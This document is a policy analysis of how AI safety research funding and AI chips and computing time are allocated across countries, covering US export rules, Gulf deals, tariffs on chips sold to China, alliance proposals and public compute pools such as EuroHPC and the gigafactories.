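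Researchers abroad can protect themselves by working on downloaded open-weight models, which they can also examine from the inside, but the strongest open models are weaker than the leading closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint test by the British and American institutes of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The task was to break into a simulated company network, which took 32 steps. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the leading American models completed 28.5. A safeguard that holds for Kimi K3 might therefore fail on a stronger model. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, though none of the agreements Britain had in September prevented the cut-off.

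### Few grantmakers, in few places

Even when no law obstructs a grant, someone has to find and assess it. Manifund's staff estimates for the thirteen funders in its bulletin add up to about 140 full-time people, including support staff. With $1.5 billion to $1.85 billion expected this year, each would handle an average of $11 million to $13 million. A $30,000 proposal from an unknown researcher in Lagos may take as long to check as a $3 million one from a familiar laboratory in Berkeley, so busy grantmakers have good reason to favour the larger one.

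Only six of the thirteen funders take general applications, and those six expect to give about 8 percent of the money. Coefficient Giving runs open calls in areas such as training programmes and new organisations, but usually finds its grantees through its own research. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for safety work, and Macroscopic doesn't answer most proposals. Grantmakers who search for recipients themselves tend to find people they already know or whom their contacts recommend. This saves time and probably weeds out many bad projects, but it misses good people outside their networks.

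The AI safety research network is concentrated around San Francisco and London. All 15 jobs that the OpenAI Foundation was advertising in November were in San Francisco. BlueDot Impact is building a campus there for more than 200 people and runs a five-day programme in the city for founders, who can receive up to $200,000. BlueDot pays the travel costs, but an applicant from Lagos may still need a visa.

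Newcomers also need supervisors. MATS, a training programme, pairs them with established researchers, mostly in Berkeley and London. A foundation can start paying a student in Nairobi within weeks, but developing an experienced supervisor there takes longer. London lost some of its supervisors when Resolution's founders left the British institute.

### Is money the limit?

Some funders act as though good organisations are scarcer than money. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving began looking for founders of new safety organisations, offering from $200,000 to more than $200 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one of its quick early grants. It would presumably have rejected more applications if it were short of money.

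Two smaller funding programmes turned down most of their applicants. The $1 million grantmaking.ai round drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 and the fund paid for 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Another small programme, for research on keeping AI systems correctable by people, funded eight of more than 100 applicants.

These figures cover applicants from everywhere, so they don't settle the question for people outside the main centres. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Two international groups that coordinate AI policy work moved to Future Matters, a nonprofit in Berlin, because the organisations running them couldn't sustain them. Founders Pledge gave Future Matters $301,600. It also gave $700,000 to two organisations preparing manipulation tests for the EU's AI Office, and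 says the Office lacked the capacity to do the work itself. Founders Pledge raises money for such grants, so it has an interest in finding gaps. The EU could easily afford $700,000, which suggests that the problem is slow public spending more than a shortage of money in Europe.

A lack of money therefore seems to be what limits small groups that the large funders don't know, and dull but useful work such as coordination. The large funders are shorter of time and contacts than of money. Giving the same grantmakers more money would do little for a researcher in Jakarta unless some of it paid for people to look for researchers there.

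### Ways round the barriers

The Astralis Foundation supports safety research and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and gave more than $30 million to over 15 organisations in its first 18 months. Its money comes from more than a dozen donors in several countries. Because it is British and Swedish, its own grants fall outside the American foundation rules, though an American foundation still has to follow them once, for its gift to Astralis. Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, so a researcher in Asia has to know someone or wait until Astralis finds them.

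Other funders let more people approve grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets about 40 people approve early grants, each from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has about one full-time employee, made 28 grants worth $2.77 million through Manifund's website this year up to November. Both approaches are fast, but they extend the field to new places only if some of the people with budgets have contacts outside the usual cities.

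Regranting, in which a local organisation receives one large grant and divides it up, can also cut legal costs. At $7,500 per equivalency determination, 33 foreign grants of $30,000 would cost about $250,000 in legal fees, a quarter of the amount granted. One grant of the same total to a local organisation would need a single determination, costing less than 1 percent of the grant. Local staff would also know the applicants better than a funder in San Francisco. Regranting could work in Singapore or South Africa, but not in India, which has forbidden recipients to pass foreign grants on to other organisations since 2020.

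## Rules for dividing chips between countries

Governments already use export licences to control which countries get fast chips, but officials mostly grant them case by case, without deciding how large each country's share should be. The United States can set shares for most of the world because its export law covers most AI chips, wherever they are made. It wrote a system of country quotas in January 2025. Since then, officials and their critics have turned to other methods, including deals with individual governments, a charge on sales, conditions for joining an alliance, and priority for American buyers.

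### Country quotas

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. The rule extended the licence requirement for fast chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the aim was to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries while still letting other countries use American AI. The full text is in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

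| Group | Members | How buyers got chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favoured | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | No licence, after signing a certificate |
| Capped | More than 100 countries, such as Brazil, India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Licence with a presumption of approval up to the country's cap, then refusal |
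| Embargoed | Macau and 22 countries, including China, Iran and Russia | Presumption of denial |

Whether a company needed a licence depended on its home country as well as where it was building. A Japanese company could build in Japan without a licence, but a Malaysian company building there needed one for anything beyond a small order of chips.

Every capped country had the same cap for 2025 to 2027, 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chips delivered before 2025 didn't count towards it. A government that gave the United States security assurances could get up to twice as much. Small orders and chips for approved data centre operators had separate limits and didn't count towards the country's cap.

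| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country cap, 2025–27 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap with government assurances | up to 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Approved national operator, per country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| The same operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |
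| Approved universal operator | 7 percent of its own compute in any one capped country, 25 percent in all of them together | no fixed number |

Universal approval was open only to companies from the United States and the favoured countries, and it covered sites in every country outside the embargoed group. American companies with this approval had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. National approval was open to companies from capped countries too, but each approval covered only one country.

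Approved operators could not have windows in their server rooms, and each site needed either a roving guard patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Operators also had to stop depending on Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment. An applicant for national approval had to explain how it would prove that its chips were still in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

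The small-order exemption was an obvious weakness. Thirty buyers each ordering the maximum for one year would have received more computing power than the country's three-year cap allowed. BIS counted orders by ultimate owner, so subsidiaries of one company shared a limit, but a smuggler could have set up front companies with different owners on paper.

Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, points out that the caps would have allowed fewer and fewer chips as chips got faster. By his figures, 50,000 H100s' worth of TPP allows about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,200 of its GB300s. The total rated computing power allowed would have stayed the same, but each capped country's share of the world's compute would have shrunk fast. A full cap was already only about 0.25 percent of the roughly 20 million H100e that Epoch AI's ownership data imply for the end of 2025.

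### The quota in Malaysia

Harithas expected Malaysia to lose more than any other country. In early 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis projected that Malaysia's data centre capacity would reach about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, with about 1.7 gigawatts of it suited to the most advanced AI chips.

The 13,200 GB300s in Malaysia's cap would fill about 183 racks of 72 chips. At up to 130 kilowatts a rack, they would draw about 24 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the planned AI capacity. Doubling the cap through government assurances would raise the share to 2.8 percent. A Malaysian company with national approval could have owned about 84,400 GB300s in 2027, enough to draw some 150 megawatts. Filling the remaining capacity would have taken eleven such companies.

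The limits would have been looser for American companies. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, so 7 percent would have let it put 350,000 in Malaysia, more than an approved Malaysian company could own there even in 2027. Google's limit would also have risen as it acquired more chips. Malaysia could therefore have hosted large data centres as long as foreigners owned most of the chips. Harithas expected local owners of half-empty buildings to lease them to American cloud companies, because they would have to make loan payments whether or not they had chips. Some American companies would still have had to change their plans. Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia, for example, would probably have taken it over the 7 percent limit.

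Total output would probably have fallen only slightly, because companies could have built elsewhere. Harithas expected Australia, with about 3 gigawatts planned, to gain most from projects diverted out of South-East Asia. Some capped countries would have gained too. The UAE, for example, had previously needed a licence for every advanced chip, and the new system offered it a predictable way to get them.

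The equal caps were hard to defend as fair because India and Luxembourg would both have been limited to the equivalent of 49,900 H100s, about 34 per million people in India and more than 70,000 per million in Luxembourg. In *AI Competition in Southeast Asia*, Noor (2025) sums up the three groups as "AI for me, maybe for thee". China's commerce ministry condemned the rule in January 2025 as an abuse of export controls.

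The security case for the caps was stronger, because fewer uncontrolled chips in South-East Asia would have left less to smuggle into China. The rule did less to limit renting. An approved operator needed permission to train the largest closed models for Chinese customers, but it could rent them chips to run finished models. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, and some of that leasing could have continued. The remote-access rule of November 2026 covers both training and running models.

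Accident risk played a small part in the design. Approved operators had to protect model weights from theft, and keeping the largest training runs in 19 countries would have meant that fewer governments had to supervise them. But the controls on weights covered only closed models, so developers could escape them by publishing their weights. Harithas thought this would push capped countries towards open-weight AI, where Chinese developers lead. A developer can't withdraw a published model if it turns out to be dangerous.

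### From non-enforcement to repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* describes the opposition from Nvidia, AMD and many of the capped countries. The chipmakers argued that the caps would push buyers towards China. The European Commission said the caps would turn dozens of countries into second-tier partners. Only 10 of the 27 EU members were in the favoured group, which excluded Poland and the Baltic states even though they are in NATO. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS itself called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

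The chipmakers' warning was overstated, at least in the short run, because Huawei had few AI chips to export. The diplomatic complaint was harder to answer, because the caps restricted friendly countries in order to stop a third country's smugglers.

BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule by press release, which left the rule's legal status unclear for eighteen months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the announcement was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was therefore still legally in effect.

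The Diffusion Rule's limbo also weakened a separate rule meant to stop chip factories from supplying Chinese designers through intermediaries. That rule relied on the worldwide licence requirement, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. Quartz (2026) reports a related doubt about whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including its country groups, controls on model weights and approval schemes for operators, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains.

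### Bargains with single governments

In the week his administration dropped the quotas, Donald Trump toured the Gulf and announced AI partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building there. The first large licences for Gulf companies were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain.

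That is more than two and a half times the country cap under the Diffusion Rule. But an approved national operator could have owned the equivalent of about 26,000 GB300s at the end of 2025 and more each quarter after that, so G42 might have obtained nearly as many chips under the quotas if it had met the conditions. The biggest change was the price of approval. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* says that the Gulf licences reportedly required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent at home.

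This condition costs the investor less than the doubling of chip costs that Tom's Hardware describes, because the investor owns the American data centre and earns money from it. Suppose an Emirati fund spends $1 billion at home and has to put another $1 billion into an American site that returns 6 percent a year, when it could have earned 8 percent elsewhere. The condition costs the fund $20 million a year, or 2 percent of its investment at home. A state fund can easily afford that. A Kenyan company that struggles to raise the first billion can't raise a second, so for Kenya the condition works much like a refusal.

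The administration considered applying similar terms to everyone. A draft rule that circulated in early 2026 would have given quick approval to orders of up to 1,000 GB300s. Medium-sized buyers would have had to disclose how they used the chips and accept American inspectors on site. Owners of 200,000 or more in one country would probably have needed an agreement between governments, and would have been required to invest in the United States. The administration withdrew the draft in March. Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* reports the Commerce Department's promise not to return to the Biden system.

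The main general programme promotes exports. The White House's July 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, set up support for "full-stack" packages, which combine chips and data centres with models, security and applications. The Commerce Department launched the programme that October, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and took public comments on its design until 28 November (Federal Register, 2025). A package still needs any export licences its chips require, so the programme helps sellers find customers but does not set how many chips a country may have.

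Bargaining favours governments with money, energy or diplomatic weight. It also lets officials tailor security terms to the risk, which a single cap for a hundred countries can't do. But outsiders can't judge unpublished terms, and a weak host government may promise more supervision than it can deliver. A buyer can also cheat more easily than by smuggling if it keeps the chips where it promised and lets a forbidden customer use them over the network. BIS can respond by withholding the next shipment, a threat that works well against a country still building a five-gigawatt campus.

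Chinese leaders present such arrangements as a way to lock other countries out. Three days after Trump signed the export order, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation.

### Charging for chips sold to China

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the American government 15 percent of their revenue from selling certain slower chips in China, including Nvidia's H20. The plan was legally doubtful, because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports and export law forbids fees for licence applications. China's restrictions on the H20 also left almost no revenue to share.

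In January 2026, the administration found another way to charge for chip exports to China, when BIS began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. A testing laboratory in the United States must check samples from every shipment before it goes to China. Because the chips are made in Taiwan, they first have to enter the United States, and a presidential proclamation that week put a 25 percent tariff on them. The charge is legally an import tax, although these chips enter the country only to be tested and sent on to China. Chips for American data centres are exempt.

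BIS also capped sales of each chip model to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. CNAS (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 percent of them (1.7 million) to American customers, so China could buy at most 850,000. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so China could add 850,000 H100e to the roughly 1.2 million it had obtained legally or made itself by the end of 2025. At $25,000 a chip, roughly the price Harithas uses for an H100, the sales would be worth about $21 billion and the tariff would raise $5.3 billion.

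If Nvidia passes the whole 25 percent tariff on to the buyer, it is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on what the buyer earns from the chips. In the two-country example at the start, a tax of that size lowers total output by only about half a percent. The tariff is the right size if harm to others cancels a fifth of the value of what Chinese users make with the chips. If the harm is closer to half of that value, the tariff is much too low.

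A charge has two advantages over a ban. The US Treasury collects money that would otherwise go to smugglers, and legal chips can undercut smuggled ones, which have sold at markups above 25 percent. Its security drawback is that it reduces demand most among buyers who care about price, such as small companies, and least among armed forces. The money also goes to the United States, although Taiwan and Japan would share the danger from a stronger Chinese army. Buyers can still avoid the charge by smuggling chips or renting them abroad.

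The licensing policy is still in force in December 2026, but it had led to few sales by early 2026. Nvidia reported in February that the US government had approved small quantities for Chinese customers, that it had earned nothing from them yet, and that it didn't know whether China would let the chips in. It is unclear how many have arrived since then. Beijing seems to object mainly to dependence on the chips rather than to their price. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied. A lower tariff wouldn't resolve that complaint.

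### Chips for members of an alliance

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a "compute coalition" of democracies. Members would approve one another's data centre investments faster and jointly support parts of the supply chain that depend on countries outside the group, such as critical minerals. They would also do safety and security research together and share standards for transparency and incident reporting. Chips would go where companies choose to build, but the faster approvals would steer more of them to members.

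Allies with little computing power would gain most. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major AI chip clusters in operation. The Gulf states would lose if members applied the democratic test strictly. The direct cost to companies would be modest, since an Emirati site is worth only 3.5 percent more than an American one in the Carnegie model. The bigger problem is that the United States has already done the opposite by giving the UAE easier access to chips than Malaysia or Brazil.

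Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a democratic lead reduces accident risk, because authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures. They want to change countries' relative progress, not speed up the overall build-up. But a coalition formed to outcompete China also gives Chinese developers a reason to hurry, and haste causes accidents too. Which effect is larger depends on whether China would slow down if it fell further behind, and there is little evidence on that.

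In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the American legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed that member countries make three commitments. They would regulate their own development of the most advanced AI to reduce risks to the public and to global security. They would share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also work together, for example through export controls, to keep non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology under international safeguards.

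Chips for Peace would base a country's access to chips on how it regulates AI, whereas the Carnegie proposal for a coalition of democracies would base it on the country's form of government. An autocracy with strict safety rules could therefore qualify under Chips for Peace but not under the Carnegie proposal, and a democracy with lax rules would face pressure to improve them. Of all the rules here, Chips for Peace connects access to chips most directly with accident risk. It also gives poorer countries a claim on the benefits in return for regulating AI safely, something they are able to do.

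Checking compliance would be hard, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily tell whether a government's AI regulator does its job. Nuclear sharing is a worrying precedent. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But a country expelled from a chip-sharing scheme would feel the loss fairly soon, because chips become outdated in about four years, while a reactor can run for forty. Members could also share benefits by renting out computing power, which the owner can switch off.

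That power to switch off is also why potential members may hesitate. After the sudden cut-off of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a member that had adopted costly safety rules in return for chips would want a guarantee that a later American president couldn't cancel the deal. China would also object to accepting limits on its AI developers from an alliance built around American chips.

### American buyers first

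The last approach gives domestic customers priority. The best-known proposal is the GAIN AI Act, which the US Senate included in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. It would have required exporters of advanced chips to China or another embargoed country to certify that American buyers had been given the first chance to buy them and weren't still waiting for their orders. Congress left it out of the final defence act that December. Nvidia opposed the bill, saying its foreign sales didn't deprive American customers of anything.

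BIS adopted a narrower version in January 2026 for the H200 and similar chips. According to another Pillsbury analysis, the exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. The first promise is easy to keep, because American customers have mostly moved on to faster chips. The second could matter more. Nvidia's H200 and its faster Blackwell chips come from closely related production lines in Taiwan, so making more H200s for China could mean fewer Blackwells for American data centres.

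Large American cloud companies gain most from priority, especially when chips are scarce, while Nvidia loses bargaining power over them. In the two-country example, if priority let the first country's buyers take all 100 units, total output would be 20 instead of 22.4, a loss of about 11 percent. The Senate bill would not have gone nearly as far, because it covered only embargoed countries. Extending priority to sales everywhere would also hurt Europe and India, and would contradict the European Commission's view that EU countries should be able to buy American chips without limits.

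Priority rules are also easy to manipulate. A seller can design a slower chip for export that no American buyer wants, as Nvidia did with the H20, and truthfully certify that nobody in the United States is waiting for it. A large American buyer could place orders mainly to block a foreign rival. A chip sold to an American company under a priority rule may still serve Chinese customers, who can apparently still rent chips inside the United States.

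Governments can combine these rules. The January 2026 policy on the H200 chip mixes a quota, a price and a home preference. The table therefore has a separate assessment of each element. Its entries for the two alliance proposals are guesses, because nobody has tried them.

| Rule | Output | Security | Accident risk | Fairness | Enforceability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country quotas | Small loss if companies can build elsewhere | Helps against smuggling, weaker on renting | Fewer countries train the largest models, but publishing weights avoids the controls | Same cap for India and Luxembourg | Licences are easy to count; front companies can split orders |
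| Bargains with governments | Chips go to countries with money and energy | Depends on terms that are mostly secret | Helps only if the deal covers it | Favours rich governments | The seller can hold back the next shipment; outsiders can't check |
| Charge on sales to China | About 0.5 percent loss in the example at a 25 percent charge | Weak, since an army can pay | No direct effect | The United States collects, other countries share the risk | Easy at the border; smuggled and rented chips escape |
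| Carnegie coalition | Small loss from avoiding Gulf sites | Good for members, may alarm China | Joint research and incident reports, but a possible race | Excludes countries by form of government | Members must agree on who counts as a democracy |
| Chips for Peace | Depends on who joins | Good if members keep their promises | Strongest link between chips and safety | Open to countries that accept the terms | Hard to check how well a government regulates |
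| American buyers first | Small loss for China alone, up to 11 percent in the example if it covers everyone | Modest | No direct effect | Worst for buyers abroad | Relies on sellers' certificates |

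## Shared public and international computing facilities

A government can buy chips, or time on them, and allocate the computing time itself, rather than deciding who may buy chips. Users apply for time, and officials or expert reviewers choose among the applications. This suits work that has no market price. A university group studying deceptive behaviour in AI models can't outbid a chatbot company for chips, even if its findings help everyone. But applicants who pay nothing have reason to request more time until an extra hour is worth almost nothing to them, so reviewers have to guess how much an extra hour would add to each project, which a price would have revealed.

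### How Europe lends out its machines

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body that buys supercomputers jointly with participating countries. Wood (2025), in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, counted 30,324 graphics chips in its eight working systems. Most are Nvidia A100s and AMD MI250Xs, released in 2020 and 2021. By rated 8-bit speed, an A100 is worth about a third of an H100 and an MI250X about a fifth, so the eight systems together are equivalent to roughly 12,000 H100s. The German machine JUPITER, which reached full capacity in November 2025, adds the equivalent of about 24,000, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). The combined 36,000 is about a fortieth of what SpaceX's Colossus 2 campus had in late November 2026.

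The EU controls only part of this time. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* puts the EU's share at 35 to 50 percent of capacity on the older machines. Organisations in Britain, Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine and Tunisia, among other countries, may apply to use machines bought before 2020. Tunisia is the only African country on EuroHPC JU's list. For newer machines, a country outside the EU must have joined one of two EU funding programmes before its organisations can apply. A laboratory in the United States or China doesn't qualify on its own.

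The rules depend on the size of the request:

| Route | Size of award | Who gets it | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playground (companies) | Small trial | First come, first served | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane (small companies) | Up to 50,000 GPU hours | First come, first served | 4 working days |
| Large Scale (companies) | Over 50,000 GPU hours | Technical and peer review | 10 working days after a twice-monthly deadline |
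| AI for Science | Fixed six-month award | Order of arrival, after peer review | Within a month of the deadline |
| Extreme Scale (science) | 100,000 to 3 million node hours | Peer review | About 6 months |

A GPU hour is the use of one chip for one hour. The maximum Fast Lane award, set out in EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, would keep about 23 chips running for three months. At the price Anthropic paid for H100s in 2024, those hours would cost about $98,000. The grant-search site Granted, which reproduces the Large Scale call, lists a maximum award of 4.6 million GPU hours on the Spanish machine MareNostrum 5, worth about $9 million at the same price. But the machine offers only 339,000 of these hours a month, so the largest award would take almost 14 months to use, and awards last at most 12.

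Access to EuroHPC JU's supercomputers is free for scientists and small AI companies, while other companies pay for what they use. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) lists three criteria for science projects: excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. Proposals that meet them get time in order of arrival, so a good proposal can lose to an adequate one that came earlier. Decisions take weeks, compared with half a year for the largest science awards.

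Demand exceeds supply on at least some machines. According to Granted's copy of the call, MareNostrum 5 and the GPU section of LUMI, a Finnish machine, were closed to new awards because of "exceptionally high demand". *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025) reports that EuroHPC JU awarded 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects, but these totals cover only awards, so the size of the excess is unclear.

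EuroHPC's totals also don't show how much computing time went to safety research. The priority fields in EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) include health, finance, farming and cybersecurity, but not AI safety. Reserving 1 percent of the 36,000 H100e for safety research would provide 360 H100e all year, worth about $6 million at Anthropic's price. For comparison, Nvidia's pledge to British researchers is worth $50 million a year.

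### The American, British and Indian pools

The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, run by the National Science Foundation with other federal agencies and companies. It combines time on government supercomputers with donated cloud credits, so its size can't be given as a single H100e figure. Nvidia's contribution was worth $30 million over two years, enough to rent at most about 880 H100s at Anthropic's price for that time. Researchers at American institutions can apply whatever their nationality, but a group based abroad can't lead a project. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the pilot's first priorities. An official task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years, far more than the pilot received.

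Britain's AI Research Resource is smaller than the European pool but more modern. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. With Dawn, a Cambridge machine with about 1,000 Intel chips, the pool had computing power equivalent to around 6,000 H100s. The government plans to expand it twentyfold by 2030. The AI Security Institute has priority access, so its safety researchers benefit more than those at universities.

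India subsidises the use of machines owned by private providers. By late 2025 its IndiaAI Mission offered about 38,000 chips of many types, at an average price of about 65 rupees ($0.70) an hour. The state pays up to 40 percent of the cost. Start-ups, students, researchers and public bodies in India can apply, and officials decide on the larger requests. The largest early award, 4,096 H100s, went to the start-up Sarvam to build an Indian language model. Users still pay something, so they have a reason not to request hours they don't need.

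| Pool | Approximate size | Who may apply | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EuroHPC | 36,000 H100e | Organisations in the EU and associated countries | Free for science and small AI companies |
| US pilot | No single total | Researchers and teachers at American institutions | Free |
| UK AI Research Resource, 2025 | 6,000 H100e | Researchers and companies based in Britain | Free for approved projects |
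| IndiaAI Mission, 2025 | 38,000 chips of mixed speed | Indian organisations and students | About $0.70 an hour |

### The gigafactories

The gigafactories that the EU plans to help fund would be much larger. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, when OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas was taking delivery of its first chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the Texas site was running 100,000 Nvidia GB200s by that December. The EU opened its call for tenders only in July 2026.

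EuroHPC moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December for large sites and to 4 February 2027 for medium ones. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" but told reporters that member states had asked for more time to arrange finance and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports a further extension for the large sites, to 30 December. EuroHPC expects sites to open within 18 months of selection, so even sites chosen early in 2027 would open in the second half of 2028, more than three years after the expressions of interest.

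| | Medium sites | Large sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size, first phase | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Minimum size, full site | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, both phases | up to €500 million | up to €1 billion |

If all seven sites were built to the minimum size, they would have 220,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) in the first phase and 600,000 when complete, or about 15 and 41 percent of Colossus 2's capacity in late November. The plan sounds larger in speeches because officials talk of 100,000 advanced chips per site, while the tender counts H100e. A consortium could meet the target for a large site with about 40,000 chips of the kind used in Colossus 2.

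Participating countries must at least match the EU contribution, which can't exceed 17 percent of a site's spending on computing equipment. At Colossus 2's cost per H100e, a site with 100,000 H100e would cost about $3.2 billion in total. Even if the cap applied to the full amount, the EU would pay at most about $540 million, less than half of its €1 billion maximum.

Governments would buy computing hours without owning the machines, at a price agreed in advance for perhaps five years. The consortium would have to cover construction and running costs. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes this as using public money to guarantee demand. The arrangement protects taxpayers from owning obsolete chips, but rental prices fall as faster chips appear, so the fixed price could be well above the market price by the fifth year.

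Some bidders doubt there will be enough customers. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports anonymous complaints that few European companies want to rent chips to train models, and that only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion is available now. The tender supports the complaint about funding, because the second phase depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Another complaint, that the sites must divide their capacity equally between training models and running them, looks overstated. The tender's fixed split covers only the time public bodies buy, and they can change it in later contracts.

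Foreign companies could be important customers. The tender lets global cloud companies manage part of a site's capacity without meeting all of the tender's rules on European control. If European demand is weak, a publicly subsidised site could end up serving mostly the customers of American cloud companies. The site must still screen the final users, and a public body must approve contracts with foreign organisations that raise security concerns.

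### Idle and ageing machines

Chinese business media reported in early 2025 that up to 80 percent of newly built AI computing capacity was unused. Many local governments had backed data centres designed for training, often far from the users who later wanted to run finished models. In July, Reuters reported that some centres were only 20 to 30 percent busy and that officials planned a national network to sell the surplus. These figures are for particular centres and don't give a national average. Each hour of computing used costs three and a half times as much at a centre that is 20 percent busy as at one that is 70 percent busy.

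China also had the most state-backed AI clusters counted in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, with 85. Europe and Central Asia had 44, North America 41 and South Asia 2. The count doesn't measure the clusters' size or use, and a government that wants to look active can raise it by building clusters nobody needs.

European machines can be fully booked and still have idle hours, because projects are awarded time in advance and some use it slowly when their code isn't ready or staff haven't arrived. LUMI's *[Information] Resource cutter postponed by 1 month* describes the remedy that EuroHPC's host centres are adopting. Since October 2025, a new large science project that has used less than 40 percent of its time after six months loses 40 percent of its resources. That frees hours for others, but it could also penalise a team that needs months of preparation before one big training run.

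LUMI and the Italian machine Leonardo have been among the world's ten fastest supercomputers since 2022, but that ranking is based on a test of high-precision arithmetic, which matters more for climate simulation than for AI. The Carnegie Endowment's model of data centres assumes a four-year replacement cycle, by which both machines' chips are already due for renewal. EuroHPC plans 15 new AI machines and one major upgrade, which would raise Europe's public AI capacity fivefold. World capacity has more than tripled each year. At that rate, Europe's public share will shrink unless it finishes the expansion within about a year and a half.

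### A CERN for AI

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a jointly run AI laboratory. Its 25 member states own it together. Each has one vote on the council and pays according to its national income. Scientific committees decide which experiments to run, and thousands of researchers from non-member countries take part.

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen likened the gigafactories to a CERN for AI when she announced them in February 2025. The comparison is loose, because industrial consortia will own the sites and commercial customers will use most of the time. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a laboratory closer to CERN that year. It would employ its own researchers, build its own large computing cluster and concentrate on trustworthy AI, at a cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years.

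That is roughly what Colossus 2 had cost by June 2026, and far more than governments have so far agreed to spend on anything similar. The EU's pilot for a shared AI research institute, called RAISE, started in November 2025 with €107 million. CERN spends roughly $1.5 billion a year, which would buy fewer than 50,000 H100e at Colossus 2's cost per unit, even if none of it went to staff or electricity.

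CERN's convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. An international AI laboratory could accept the ban on military work but could not always publish its results, since a finding about how to make a model break into networks would help attackers. It would have to keep some research secret and decide which members may see it. Politics can also divide members and partners, as when CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine.

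American export law would also affect membership. If the laboratory were outside the United States and used Nvidia chips, the November 2026 limit on remote access would apply to its Chinese users. A world laboratory with China as a full member would therefore need the US government's continuing consent.

### Money and machines for poorer countries

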